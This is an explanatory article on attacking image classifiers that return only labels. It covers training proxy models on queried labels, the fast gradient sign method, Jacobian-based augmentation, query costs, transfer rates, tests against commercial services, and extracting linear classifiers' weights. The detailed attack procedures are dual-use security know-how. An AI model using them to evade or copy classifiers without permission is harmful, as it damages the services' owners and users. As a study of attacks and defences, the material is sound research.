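# Training a Proxy Model on Hard Labels to Approximate a Classifier's Gradients: Attacks and Defences

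## Classifiers, gradients and the attacker who sees only labels

Training a proxy model on hard labels is a way of attacking a classifier that the attacker can use but cannot inspect. A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or an email, to one of a fixed set of classes. Many companies run classifiers on their own servers and sell access to them. A customer sends an input (one query) and gets back a class. In 2013, two research groups independently found an effective way to compute adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a neural network misclassify them (NIST, 2025).

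The 2013 methods need the model's gradient, which cannot be computed without access to the model's internals. An outsider can instead send the service a batch of inputs, record the answers, train a proxy model on the resulting pairs, and use its gradients in place of those of the original model, called the victim classifier. Some services return a probability with each class, called a confidence score. Others return only the most likely class, called a hard label. An operator can switch from confidence scores to hard labels with almost no effort, but how much protection this gives is an open question.

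### From input to label

To a neural network an image is a list of numbers $x$, one for each pixel (three if the image is in colour). From these the network computes one raw number per class, the logit $z_i$. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes them add up to one. With two classes and logits of 6.9 and 0, softmax gives 99.9% and 0.1%. The hard label is the class with the largest $p_i$, which is also the class with the largest logit because softmax keeps the order.

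Returning only the class with the largest score discards nearly all the information in the scores. If a service has ten classes, a label gives the customer at most 3.3 bits per query. If the service returned scores instead, the customer would get nine independent numbers per query, to as many decimal places as the service prints.

### The input gradient and the fast gradient sign method

Developers train a classifier by reducing its loss, $L$, a measure of how wrong it is. The loss is usually cross-entropy, which for a single input is $-\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct class $y$. It is close to zero when the model is confident and right, and large when the model is confident and wrong. Training adjusts the model's weights while holding the data fixed. An attacker instead holds the weights fixed and calculates how the loss changes with each component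 of the input. The vector of these rates of change is the input gradient, $\nabla_x L$, or "the gradient" for short.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned it into a one-line attack, the fast gradient sign method:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the most the attacker will change any one pixel. If the loss were linear in the input, the attacker would increase it most by moving every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. The formula does this, so it uses only the sign of each slope, not its size.

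Suppose an "image" has four pixels and the victim has two classes, airplane and cat. The cat logit is fixed at 0, and the airplane logit is a weighted sum of the pixels. For the input below, that sum is 1.6, so the victim classifies it as an airplane, with probability 83.2%. In this model, the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel is that pixel's weight times $-(1 - 0.832)$.

| Pixel | Value | Weight | Gradient of the loss | Sign | Value after a step of 0.25 |
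|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 2 | −0.34 | − | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.30 | −1 | 0.17 | + | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 3 | −0.50 | − | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.40 | −2 | 0.34 | + | 0.65 |

The step lowers the airplane logit by 0.25 × (2 + 1 + 3 + 2) = 2, from 1.6 to −0.4. The victim now predicts cat with probability 59.9%.

A change of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 is hardly subtle, but four pixels is very few. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the shift in the logit is $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ the number of inputs, so it grows with the size of the image while the change to each pixel does not. Keep the average weight at 2 and suppose there are 1,000 pixels. A change of 1/255 per pixel, the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can record, then moves the logit by 7.8. That would overturn even the 99.9% verdict above, whose margin was 6.9. (Real models with more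 pixels usually have smaller weights, so this illustrates the scaling and is no estimate for any actual system.)

Random changes to the pixels mostly cancel out, so they move the logit much less than changes of the same size that follow the gradient. With 1,000 pixels and weights of plus or minus 2, random changes typically move it about a thirtieth as far. An attacker without access to the gradient loses this information about which direction to change each pixel.

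The method is exact for linear models like this one. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on one that separated handwritten 3s from 7s, and altering the images with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A deep network is only roughly linear, but one they trained on all ten digits still misclassified 89.4% of the altered images at the same setting.

### What happens to the gradient when the scores disappear

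Suppose the attacker cannot see the four-pixel victim's weights but does receive its scores. Raising the first pixel from 0.60 to 0.61 lifts the airplane score from 83.2% to 83.5%, so that pixel counts towards airplane. Three more such queries, one for each remaining pixel, give the rest of the gradient.

With hard labels, the same four queries return "airplane" four times. The label is constant throughout the region of inputs that the victim assigns to one class, so its gradient there is zero. At the decision boundary, the surface where one class gives way to another, the label jumps and has no gradient. The boundary is infinitely thin, so a randomly chosen input will practically never lie on it, and mathematicians therefore call the gradient zero "almost everywhere".

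OpenAI's blog post *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) illustrates this contrast with a thought experiment. If a model outputs "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat", a tiny change to the image slightly changes those probabilities, and the gradient shows which changes favour "cat". If the same model outputs only "airplane", a tiny change to the image doesn't change the output, so the attacker can't tell which changes favour "cat". The model still labels every image as it did before, including the airplanes it misclassifies as cats, so hiding the scores makes its errors harder to find without fixing any of them.

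The argument so far is purely logical and holds for any classifier. The post then concludes that hiding the gradient achieved nothing, because the attacker can train a smooth model of their own, make adversarial examples for it and try them on the victim, which will "very often" misclassify them too. This claim is empirical. It depends on how often such examples also fool the victim and how many queries the attacker needs to train their model, and the post gives no figures for either. Ian Goodfellow and Nicolas Papernot helped write both the post and the paper that introduced the proxy attack, so the post should not count as independent confirmation.

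### Gradient masking

OpenAI's example is one of a family of defences called gradient masking, which deny the attacker a useful gradient without removing the inputs that the model gets wrong. The post credits the term to Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *On the Integrity of Deep Learning Oracles*, now better known as *Practical Black-Box Attacks*. They meant defences built into the model itself. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) describes how these work. The developer trains the model to react as little as possible to small changes in its input, which flattens its output around each training example. An attacker who starts from such an example finds slopes close to zero in every direction, although inputs that the model gets wrong may be only a short distance away. A proxy trained without the defence is not flattened in this way, and its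 gradient points towards those inputs.

Withholding scores leaves the model's gradient intact, and its owner can still compute it, whereas gradient masking makes the gradient hard to use even for someone who holds the weights. Both defences leave the model's mistakes in place. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* draws the general conclusion that an attack through a proxy can evade any defence of this kind. The argument shows that a weakness remains, but not how much effort an attacker would need to find it.

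Masking can also be accidental. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) counts unintentional cases as masking too, and warns that both kinds create a false sense of robustness. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list signs that help a developer recognise masking. The most telling is that an attack from outside does better than an attack with full access to the model. An attacker with full access can do everything an outsider can, so if the outsider does better, the model's gradients must be misleading. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) objects to treating masking as all-or-nothing and proposes measuring its extent.

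### What the attacker knows, can do and wants

Security researchers set out their assumptions about an attacker in a threat model. In the one that Papernot and colleagues use, the attacker knows what the classifier is for (reading handwritten digits, say) and what its inputs and outputs look like, but not its architecture, weights or training data. The attacker can submit any input and read the label. The attacker wants to find the smallest change to a legitimate input that gives it a different label, so that a human observer doesn't notice it.

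NIST calls this black-box access, as against white-box access, where the attacker has full knowledge of the system. It divides black-box attacks into score-based ones, which use confidence scores or logits, and decision-based ones, which use labels alone. (NIST describes the proxy attack of Papernot and colleagues as using score-based queries, but their paper is explicit that the attacker sees only labels.)

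An attacker cannot query every possible input. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades can take about $10^{1888}$ forms. Queries also cost money, and making many of them makes the attacker easier to detect, so the number of queries the attacker can make matters as much as the kind of answer each query returns.

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two motives for training a copy of someone else's model, theft and reconnaissance. A thief wants a model that does the same job as the original without the cost of developing it. An attacker doing reconnaissance wants the copy's gradients to prepare a further attack.

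Borrowing gradients can be much the easier of the two. The four-pixel victim described earlier has weights of 2, −1, 3 and −2. A proxy with weights 1, −2, 1 and −1 is a poor copy, but the signs match, so the fast gradient sign method produces exactly the same adversarial example from it. A proxy with weights 1, 1, 1 and −2 has the second sign wrong. A step of 0.25 fools this proxy but narrowly fails against the victim, whose airplane logit falls only to 0.1, while a step of 0.3 succeeds. An attacker can therefore make up for a mediocre proxy, up to a point, with a larger and more visible change.

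### Accuracy, fidelity and transfer rate

Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, a review of attacks that copy models, describe three common measures of success. Write $f$ for the victim, $\hat f$ for the proxy, $y_i$ for the correct class of test input $x_i$, and $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ for a function that equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Then

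$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big(\hat f(x_i) = y_i\big), \qquad \text{Fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big(\hat f(x_i) = f(x_i)\big)$$

An attacker who wants to steal a model's capabilities cares about accuracy, the share of inputs the proxy labels correctly. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the proxy and victim give the same label, right or wrong. The two conflict whenever the victim makes mistakes. If the victim is right 95% of the time, a proxy that is always right has a fidelity of only 95%. Fidelity also depends on which inputs are used to measure it. Jagielski and colleagues note that someone making adversarial examples cares about agreement on altered inputs, and high fidelity on ordinary test images does not guarantee such agreement.

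The transfer rate takes the adversarial examples $x_i'$ that fool the proxy and counts how many also change the victim's answer:

$$\text{Transfer rate} = \frac{\sum_i \mathbb{1}\big(\hat f(x_i') \neq \hat f(x_i) \text{ and } f(x_i') \neq f(x_i)\big)}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}\big(\hat f(x_i') \neq \hat f(x_i)\big)}$$

The transfer rate is the measure closest to what the attacker wants, and the hardest to compare between papers. It is calculated only over attempts that fool the proxy, so if half of an attacker's attempts fool the proxy and 80% of those fool the victim, the transfer rate is 80% but only 40% of all attempts fool both. The size of the permitted change, $\varepsilon$, matters even more, and a transfer rate means very little without it. In the twelve papers for which Oliynyk and colleagues tabulated it, the largest change per pixel ranged from 0.01 to 0.9, and they conclude that the published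 rates cannot be used to rank the attacks.

### Kinds of evidence

Proofs establish what is possible in principle for the models their assumptions cover. Jagielski and colleagues prove that certain small networks are impractical to copy exactly. A two-layer network with 30 units that reads 8-bit pixels would take about $10^{24}$ queries, because it outputs zero for almost every input and the attacker has to find an exception by chance. The theorem assumes that the attacker can see the logits, so the difficulty does not come from hiding them. An attacker who only wants gradients also does not need an exact copy.

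Laboratory experiments are the best source on the effect of hiding scores, because the researchers own the victim model. They can compute its true gradient, compare it with the proxy's, and change the form of the victim's answers while keeping everything else the same. But the experiments are narrow. Of the 47 papers on copying image classifiers that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed, 38 used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. At most eleven papers shared the same assumptions about the attacker.

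A successful test on a commercial service shows that an attack works on a model its inventors did not build, but the tester can rarely find out why it succeeded or what would have happened if the service had returned a different kind of answer. Reports of real incidents show what attackers do in practice, which may be much cruder. For example, NIST cites a study of a commercial phishing detector that attackers evaded by cropping, masking or blurring their images.

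Athalye and colleagues observe that one working attack is enough to show that a defence can be bypassed, while the defender has to show that no attack can succeed. A failed attack on a service that returns only labels is therefore weaker evidence than a successful one, though the failure is stronger evidence the harder the experimenters tried to break the defence.

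## How a proxy model is trained from labels, and the first experiments

By 2016, researchers knew that adversarial examples made for one model often fool another trained for the same task. To exploit this, an attacker needed a large labelled dataset to train their own model. Papernot and colleagues removed that requirement. Their attacker starts with about a hundred inputs, generates thousands of synthetic ones, and has the victim model label them all.

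### The algorithm

Training the proxy takes five steps:

1. Collect a few inputs of the kind the victim classifies, known as seeds. For a digit classifier, ten images of each digit will do.
2. Choose an architecture for the proxy, meaning the type, number and size of its layers. For images, the usual choice is a convolutional network, which looks for the same small patterns all over the picture.
3. Send the victim every input that does not have a label yet, and record the answers.
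4. Train the proxy from scratch on all the labelled inputs.
5. Make one new input from each existing one, by moving it a short way in a direction taken from the proxy's gradient. Go back to step 3.

After a set number of rounds, the attacker stops, applies the fast gradient sign method to the proxy and sends the resulting images to the victim.

Step 5 was the new idea, and Papernot and colleagues call it Jacobian-based dataset augmentation. The Jacobian of the proxy $F$, written $J_F$, is a table of slopes with one row for each class. Each row lists how the proxy's probability for that class changes with each pixel. The attacker takes the row for the label $\tilde O(x)$ that the victim gave to $x$, keeps only the signs, and computes

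$$x' = x + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{sgn}\big(J_F(x)[\tilde O(x)]\big)$$

The step size $\lambda$ was usually 0.1, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The proxy's output changes quickly in this direction, so the labels the victim gives there should help locate its decision boundary.

As written, the formula raises the proxy's score for the label, which pushes the image deeper into its class. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, and *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (2019) use the gradient of the loss instead. The loss is $-\ln p_y$, so its slopes have the opposite sign to those of $p_y$, and this version moves the image towards the boundary. An attacker may want to use both directions, because Papernot and colleagues found that reversing the sign of $\lambda$ every few rounds gave a proxy that matched the victim better. They suggest that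 after several rounds in one direction, many pixels become fully black or white and can go no further.

The four-pixel victim from the previous section classifies the original image as an airplane, with a logit of 1.6. Suppose the attacker has a proxy whose weights have the same signs as the victim's, and moves the image towards the boundary in steps of 0.15 that lower the proxy's airplane score. The first step lowers the victim's logit to 0.4, and the label is still "airplane". The second lowers it to −0.8, and the label becomes "cat". The attacker sees only the labels, but can tell from them that the boundary lies between the two images. The next round of training fits the proxy to both labels.

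### Why random images make poor queries

Papernot and colleagues also tried training proxies on random images of Gaussian noise, which are easier to generate, but these proxies failed to learn the task. They thought this was probably because noise looks nothing like the inputs the victim normally receives.

Lee, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations*, queried a digit classifier with images in which every pixel was random, and most of the images received the same label. A proxy trained on these labels fitted them well by predicting that class for every input, and it did no better than guessing on real digits. A ten-class label carries the full 3.3 bits of information only if all the classes are equally common. If 99% of the labels are one class and the other nine classes share the rest, a label carries about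 0.1 bits on average.

Juuti and colleagues tested an older attack that starts with random images and searches for points near the proxy's decision boundary. They gave the attacker full confidence scores. After 102,400 queries with artificial images, the proxy's agreement with the victim on real digits was only 6.3%, on a measure that gives each digit equal weight. A proxy trained by the method of Papernot and colleagues reached 40.0% from only the labels of its 100 seeds, which were real digits.

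### Counting the queries

Each round doubles the number of inputs. Old inputs keep their labels, so the total number of queries after $\rho$ rounds is the size of the final set, $n \cdot 2^{\rho}$ for $n$ seeds. A hundred seeds become 6,400 inputs after six rounds and 102,400 after ten. In 2018, Lee and colleagues put the price of commercial image classification at about $1 to $10 per thousand queries. At those prices, six rounds would cost $6 to $64 and ten rounds $102 to $1,024. These costs are small, so the main reason to make fewer queries is to avoid detection.

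Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, a companion study, reduced the number with a technique called reservoir sampling. The attacker doubles the set for the first $\sigma$ rounds as before. In each later round, the attacker picks $\kappa$ inputs at random from the existing set and makes new inputs from those only. The total is then

$$n \cdot 2^{\sigma} + \kappa\,(\rho - \sigma)$$

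With 100 seeds, three rounds of doubling and then seven rounds of 400 new inputs each require 800 + 2,800 = 3,600 queries, instead of the 102,400 required by ten rounds of doubling.

The saving reduced the proxy's fidelity somewhat. After nine rounds against a neural network, a proxy trained with alternating steps agreed with the victim on 89.28% of test digits. Adding reservoir sampling lowered this to 82.90%, which was still above the original method's 78.01%.

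Doubling is wasteful partly because it can generate the same image many times. If the signs of the proxy's gradient did not change between rounds, the seed $x$ would produce the same neighbour every time, and six rounds would yield 64 entries per seed but only seven different images. Retraining changes some of the signs, so the real waste is smaller, but Juuti and colleagues saw new points pile up on old ones in a two-dimensional example. In their test on digits, the proxy's agreement with the victim on random images stopped rising after 6,400 queries.

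Even so, the attack needs far fewer queries than copying a network exactly. Papernot and colleagues cite an earlier attack that used 108,200 queries to recover the 2,225 parameters of a small network. They gave up any guarantee that the copy would be accurate, which let them train proxies with over 100,000 parameters on 2,000 queries.

### The blinded test on MetaMind

MetaMind was a startup that trained classifiers for its customers and ran them online. Papernot and colleagues uploaded the 50,000 training images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. After 36 hours the service gave them access to a classifier with 94.97% accuracy. They called the test blinded because MetaMind did not tell them the classifier's architecture or how it was trained. The service returned probabilities for all ten digits, but the researchers kept only the top label, which simulated a service that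 hides its scores.

For seeds they used 100 images from MNIST's test set, which MetaMind had not seen. The proxy's accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off:

| Round | Labels collected | Proxy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 24.86% |
| 1 | 200 | 41.37% |
| 2 | 400 | 65.38% |
| 3 | 800 | 74.86% |
| 4 | 1,600 | 80.36% |
| 5 | 3,200 | 79.18% |
| 6 | 6,400 | 81.20% |

The last 4,800 queries added less than one percentage point, but they may still have helped the attack a little. On a victim the researchers trained themselves, longer runs raised the transfer rate by 3 to 9 points for changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, but slightly lowered it for larger changes.

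The researchers then used the final proxy to alter MNIST's test images and sent them to MetaMind. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the classifier mislabelled 84.24% of the altered images. Many of the wrong labels were 4s and 8s. At $\varepsilon = 0.25$, for example, it labelled 89% of the 3s as 8s.

Using MNIST images as seeds gave the attacker an advantage, because MetaMind's training images came from the same collection. The researchers therefore repeated the attack with 100 digits they wrote on a laptop trackpad. The resulting proxy was much less accurate, at 67.00%, but 78.72% of its adversarial examples transferred at $\varepsilon = 0.3$.

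Neither proxy was a faithful copy. If the victim is right on 94.97% of digits and the proxy on 81.20%, they must disagree on at least 13.77%, so fidelity is at most about 86%. For the proxy with handwritten seeds, it is at most about 72%. Although that proxy disagreed with MetaMind on more than a quarter of ordinary digits, MetaMind misclassified over three quarters of the digits altered using it. Papernot and colleagues attribute this to a correlation between the signs of the two models' gradients.

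The attack needed large changes to the images, however. MetaMind's error rate was 50.28% at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and only 14.86% at 0.1, and it would have misclassified about 5% of the digits without any alteration. A change of 0.3 is about 76 of the 255 steps between black and white. Papernot and colleagues describe changes of this size as hard for people to distinguish, but the changes turn patches of the black background dark grey, which a person would notice. The digit stays readable, so the victim's answer is clearly a mistake.

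### Traffic signs

Papernot and colleagues also attacked a traffic-sign classifier that they had trained on their own computers. It sorted 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs into 43 types of sign. Two of their proxies started from 1,000 seeds and a third from 500, and all three went through six rounds. By the doubling rule, the first two used 64,000 labels each and the third used 32,000. The dataset has 39,209 training images, so each of the larger attacks used more labels than a developer would have needed to train a classifier from scratch.

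At $\varepsilon = 0.3$, between 64.24% and 69.03% of the adversarial examples transferred. The two proxies with 1,000 seeds had an accuracy of 71.42%. The proxy with 500 seeds had an accuracy of only 60.12%, but its adversarial examples transferred about as well or better. The researchers concluded that a proxy's accuracy is a poor predictor of how well its adversarial examples transfer.

This dataset contains up to 30 successive photographs of the same physical sign. Juuti and colleagues point out that the 2016 experiment allowed photographs of one sign to appear in both the attacker's images and the test images. They repeated the attack with no sign in both sets, starting from ten seeds per class and making about 110,000 queries. With the signs separated, the proxy's agreement with the victim was only 16.9%. Better training settings raised it to 39.6%, which is still low, but all of that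 proxy's adversarial examples fooled the victim at $\varepsilon = 0.25$.

### Amazon and Google

The researchers also uploaded MNIST to Amazon Machine Learning and Google's Cloud Prediction service, and each service trained a classifier on it. Both classifiers were about 92% accurate. Amazon's service returned confidence scores, which the researchers again discarded. They attacked each classifier with two kinds of proxy: a neural network and a logistic regression, which is a linear model like the four-pixel victim. The table gives the share of 10,000 altered digits that each service misclassified at $\varepsilon = 0.3$. "Refined" proxies were trained with alternating steps and reservoir sampling.

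| Proxy | Queries | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 800 | 87.44% | 84.50% |
| Neural network | 6,400 | 96.78% | 97.17% |
| Neural network, refined | 2,000 | 95.68% | 91.57% |
| Logistic regression | 800 | 96.19% | 88.94% |
| Logistic regression | 6,400 | 96.43% | 92.05% |
| Logistic regression, refined | 2,000 | 95.83% | 97.72% |

These rates are higher than MetaMind's, with as few as an eighth of the queries. Papernot and colleagues found a likely reason in Amazon's documentation, which described its classifier as a logistic regression. The fast gradient sign method works exceptionally well on such models, and one of the proxies was also a logistic regression. Amazon's 96.19% is therefore weak evidence of how well the attack would work on a deep network. Google had not disclosed its method, but the researchers suspected that it was also simple.

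Papernot and colleagues reported the attacks to all three companies. The attacks harmed nobody, because they targeted only models created for the researchers' own account. This also limits what the tests prove. The researchers did not control how the services trained the models, but they chose the task and supplied the data. They did not attack a classifier that any of the companies had built for its own use, and all three tests used the same small greyscale images of digits.

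### Victims of other types

The attack needs a gradient only from the proxy, so the victim can be a classifier that has none. In the companion study, Papernot and colleagues tried the attack on five types of classifier, all trained on MNIST. Two of them, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier, have no usable gradient even for their owner. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, each checking whether one pixel is above some threshold. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training images and gives a new image the label of the one it most resembles. The other three were a neural network, a logistic regression and a support vector machine, which separates classes with flat boundaries placed as far as possible from the training examples.

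The first experiments measured transfer between models trained on the original data, without any querying. When models of the same type were trained on different parts of the data, over 94% of adversarial examples transferred between logistic regressions and at least 49% between neural networks. Examples made for logistic regression also transferred well to other types of model, and 91.43% of them fooled the support vector machine and 87.42% the decision tree. Neural networks were the most resistant to examples made for other types, misclassifying between 0.82% and 38.27% of them. A committee of all five classifiers, which returned the most popular answer, still misclassified 44.14% of the examples made for logistic regression.

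Examples made for decision trees may have transferred badly, producing the low end of these ranges, because the changes were so small. The researchers matched the average size of the changes at 11.5% for most types of model, but their method for attacking decision trees made changes of only 1.05%.

They then trained proxies on each victim's labels. The table shows how often the proxies agreed with their victims on ordinary test digits after nine rounds with alternating steps.

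| Victim | Neural-network proxy | Logistic-regression proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 89.28% | 69.20% |
| Logistic regression | 89.16% | 84.01% |
| Support vector machine | 83.79% | 82.19% |
| Nearest neighbour | 85.67% | 71.02% |
| Decision tree | 61.10% | 34.14% |

The neural-network proxy copied the nearest-neighbour classifier almost as well as it copied another neural network, but the decision tree was much harder to copy. This may be because the tree's boundary is made up of many small cuts along single pixels. Papernot and colleagues suggest instead that the tree was harder to copy because it is not differentiable, but a nearest-neighbour classifier is not differentiable either.

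A decision tree can be easy to fool even when it is hard to copy. The tree misclassified 87.42% of the adversarial examples made using a logistic regression that was trained on the same data as the tree, without any of the tree's outputs. Support vector machines made poor proxies. They matched 79.80% of the labels from another support vector machine, but only about 12% of those from a neural network or logistic regression, barely more than the 10% expected from guessing.

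### Does the attacker need to guess the architecture?

An attacker who knows that the victim is a neural network usually does not know its layers. Papernot and colleagues tested nine proxy architectures against a victim trained locally on digits, with $\varepsilon = 0.4$. The proxy with the same architecture as the victim had a transfer rate of 75.74%, and the other eight ranged from 43.48% to 65.95%. Papernot and colleagues describe the effect of architecture as limited, although the best and worst proxies differ by 32 percentage points. The three worst were the only ones without convolutional layers.

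Juuti and colleagues reached a different conclusion after pairing victims and proxies with one to five layers in every combination. Transfer was lower in 19 of the 20 pairs with different numbers of layers, though in two of those by less than 1%. Against a three-layer victim, the transfer rate was 78.4% with a three-layer proxy and about 12% with a single-layer one. Proxies more complex than the victim copied its labels well, but their adversarial examples usually transferred worse than those of a matching proxy.

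*Delving into Data* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2021) tried six well-known convolutional image networks as proxies for a 16-layer victim that classified small colour photographs, training them on queries from a newer method. With labels only, success rates ranged from 22.57% for the simplest proxy to 28.72% for a 34-layer one. The proxy with the victim's architecture came fifth, at 25.28%. Together, the three studies suggest that an attack is much less successful with a crude proxy, but that the proxy doesn't need the victim's exact design if it is a capable network of the right general type.

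### How later attacks changed the recipe

The 2016 success rates depended heavily on the victims. When Juuti and colleagues ran the original method on digits with 102,400 queries, the proxy agreed with their victim on 95.1% of test images. Only 24.4% of its adversarial examples transferred at $\varepsilon = 0.25$, compared with 73.67% against MetaMind at the same $\varepsilon$. Random changes of that size fooled Juuti and colleagues' victim 7.5% of the time.

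These results conflict less than they appear to. Papernot and colleagues recorded a transfer rate of 22.35% at $\varepsilon = 0.25$ in one of their own tests on a locally trained victim, close to the later figure. MetaMind's classifier was probably an easy target, since its accuracy was about 95% on a task where the victim models used by Juuti and colleagues averaged 98%.

Attackers could recover much of the lost performance without new queries. Juuti and colleagues replaced the fast gradient sign method's single step with eleven smaller ones and recomputed the gradient after each. With the same proxies, this raised the transfer rate from 24.4% to 57.4%. They also tuned the proxy's training settings on the seeds, which raised agreement with the victim from 40.0% to 82.9% with 100 labelled digits and no generated images. Lee and colleagues shifted the labelled images slightly during training,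 also without new queries. This raised the proxy's accuracy by about 85% when the attacker had 150 images.

Juuti and colleagues also changed the queries. They moved each image towards another class chosen at random, instead of always away from its current class, and this produced fewer duplicates. With their new settings and the same number of queries, the transfer rate on digits rose from 56.2% to 87.7%. The share of examples that the victim assigned to the wrong class the attacker had chosen rose from 10.6% to almost 40%.

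Later researchers also stopped treating a change of 0.3 per pixel as small. Wang and colleagues allowed only 8/255, about a tenth as much, and counted only images that the victim had classified correctly before the change. Under these rules, with labels only, the 2016 method succeeded between 11.48% and 29.00% of the time against nine victims trained on four datasets. Success again depended heavily on the victim, and the method reached 80.29% against a sample digit classifier from a Microsoft Azure tutorial.

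The largest change was in the source of the queries. According to *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, an attacker who lacks the victim's training data can either generate synthetic images, as Papernot and colleagues did, or use natural images collected for some other purpose. Wang and colleagues compared the original method with Knockoff Nets, which uses natural images. When the victims returned only labels, Knockoff Nets did better against eight of the nine.

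The victim's own training images were the worst queries for this purpose, with lower success rates than the 2016 method against every victim. Lee and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since they got their best copies from natural images like those the victim had trained on, and worse ones from Jacobian-based augmentation. But they were measuring agreement on ordinary images. They observed that the victim misclassifies many of the augmented images, so a proxy trained on them learns the victim's mistakes. This harms a copy meant to work as a classifier, but an attacker who wants adversarial examples is looking for such mistakes. Wang and colleagues argue that queries near the decision boundary are what make a proxy useful for finding them.

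A proxy can learn something from the victim's labels even when the query images do not resemble the victim's training data. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes a test that queried a classifier of microscope images of tissue with everyday photographs and images from a different medical collection. Proxies trained on the resulting labels reached roughly 36% to 40% accuracy, compared with 86% for the victim and 11% for random guessing among the nine classes.

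*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) still lists the proxy's architecture and the gathering of training data through queries as the attacker's two main problems, and notes that some researchers now use reinforcement learning or evolutionary algorithms to choose the queries. Others use an image generator to create the queries, so the attacker needs no real images from the victim's task. In *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025), the attacker first trains the proxy on a large set of generated images before querying the victim. The attacker then selects the same number of images from each category, queries the victim once with each and trains the proxy further on the labels it returns. Most of the learning happens before the first query, so the victim's operator sees much less of the attack than in 2016.

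## Mathematical results: what labels alone reveal about a classifier

Experiments with proxies show how well particular attacks did, but not how much an attacker could learn from labels in principle. For some kinds of classifier, mathematics gives a definite answer. The simplest case is a linear classifier with two inputs, which answers "yes" when

$$3x_1 + 4x_2 > 5$$

and "no" otherwise. Suppose the attacker knows that the classifier is linear, but doesn't know the three numbers. The classifier answers "no" at (0, 0) and "yes" at (2, 0), so its boundary crosses the first axis somewhere between those points. The attacker tries the midpoint, (1, 0), gets "no", and now knows that the crossing lies between 1 and 2. Each further query halves the interval. After ten queries the interval is only 0.002 wide, and the true crossing, at 1.667, lies inside it. Ten more queries along the second axis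 find the crossing at 1.25.

A line that crosses the axes at $a$ and $b$ has the equation $x_1/a + x_2/b = 1$, so its weights are proportional to $1/a$ and $1/b$, which here are 0.6 and 0.8. From about 20 labels, the attacker has found the direction of the gradient, (0.6, 0.8), to within about 0.1%.

If a classifier with two inputs is a logistic regression, an attacker who sees confidence scores instead of only labels can recover its weights and constant term in three queries. For example, if the score for "yes" is $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ with $z = 3x_1 + 4x_2 - 5$, the attacker can compute $z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ from each score. The scores at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are 0.67%, 11.92% and 26.89%, which give $z$ = −5, −2 and −1. The value at (0, 0) is the constant term, −5. Moving one unit along the first axis adds 3 and one unit along the second adds 4, so the weights are 3 and 4.

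### From two inputs to thousands

Searching along the axes from zero works badly for images, because the boundary may cross an axis far outside the range of possible pixel values. The attacker can start from any point on the boundary instead. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, describe the procedure for $d$ inputs. The attacker steps off the boundary by a small amount $\alpha$ along the first axis. For each axis $i$ in turn, a binary search then finds the distance $\beta_i$ that leads back to the boundary. A large weight needs only a short distance to make up for the step, so the weights are proportional to

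$$\left(\frac{1}{\beta_1}, \frac{1}{\beta_2}, \ldots, \frac{1}{\beta_d}\right)$$

In the two-input example, a step of 0.3 from (1.667, 0) along the first axis can be undone by a move of −0.3 along the same axis or −0.225 along the second. The reciprocals of these moves, −3.33 and −4.44, are in the ratio 3 to 4.

An attacker can recover the gradient of a linear classifier of 784-pixel images from 785 scores. With labels alone, the attacker needs about 7,840 queries if the search halves the interval ten times for each pixel. Hiding the scores therefore multiplies the number of queries by the number of binary digits of precision the attacker wants.

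For a linear classifier, the fast gradient sign method needs only the sign of each weight, which an attacker can learn from one label per pixel. The attacker finds a point just on the "yes" side of the boundary, then raises one pixel slightly. If the label changes to "no", that pixel's weight is negative. If it doesn't, the weight is positive or too small to matter. This takes about 800 queries, almost the same as with scores, so hiding the scores gives almost no protection against this attacker.

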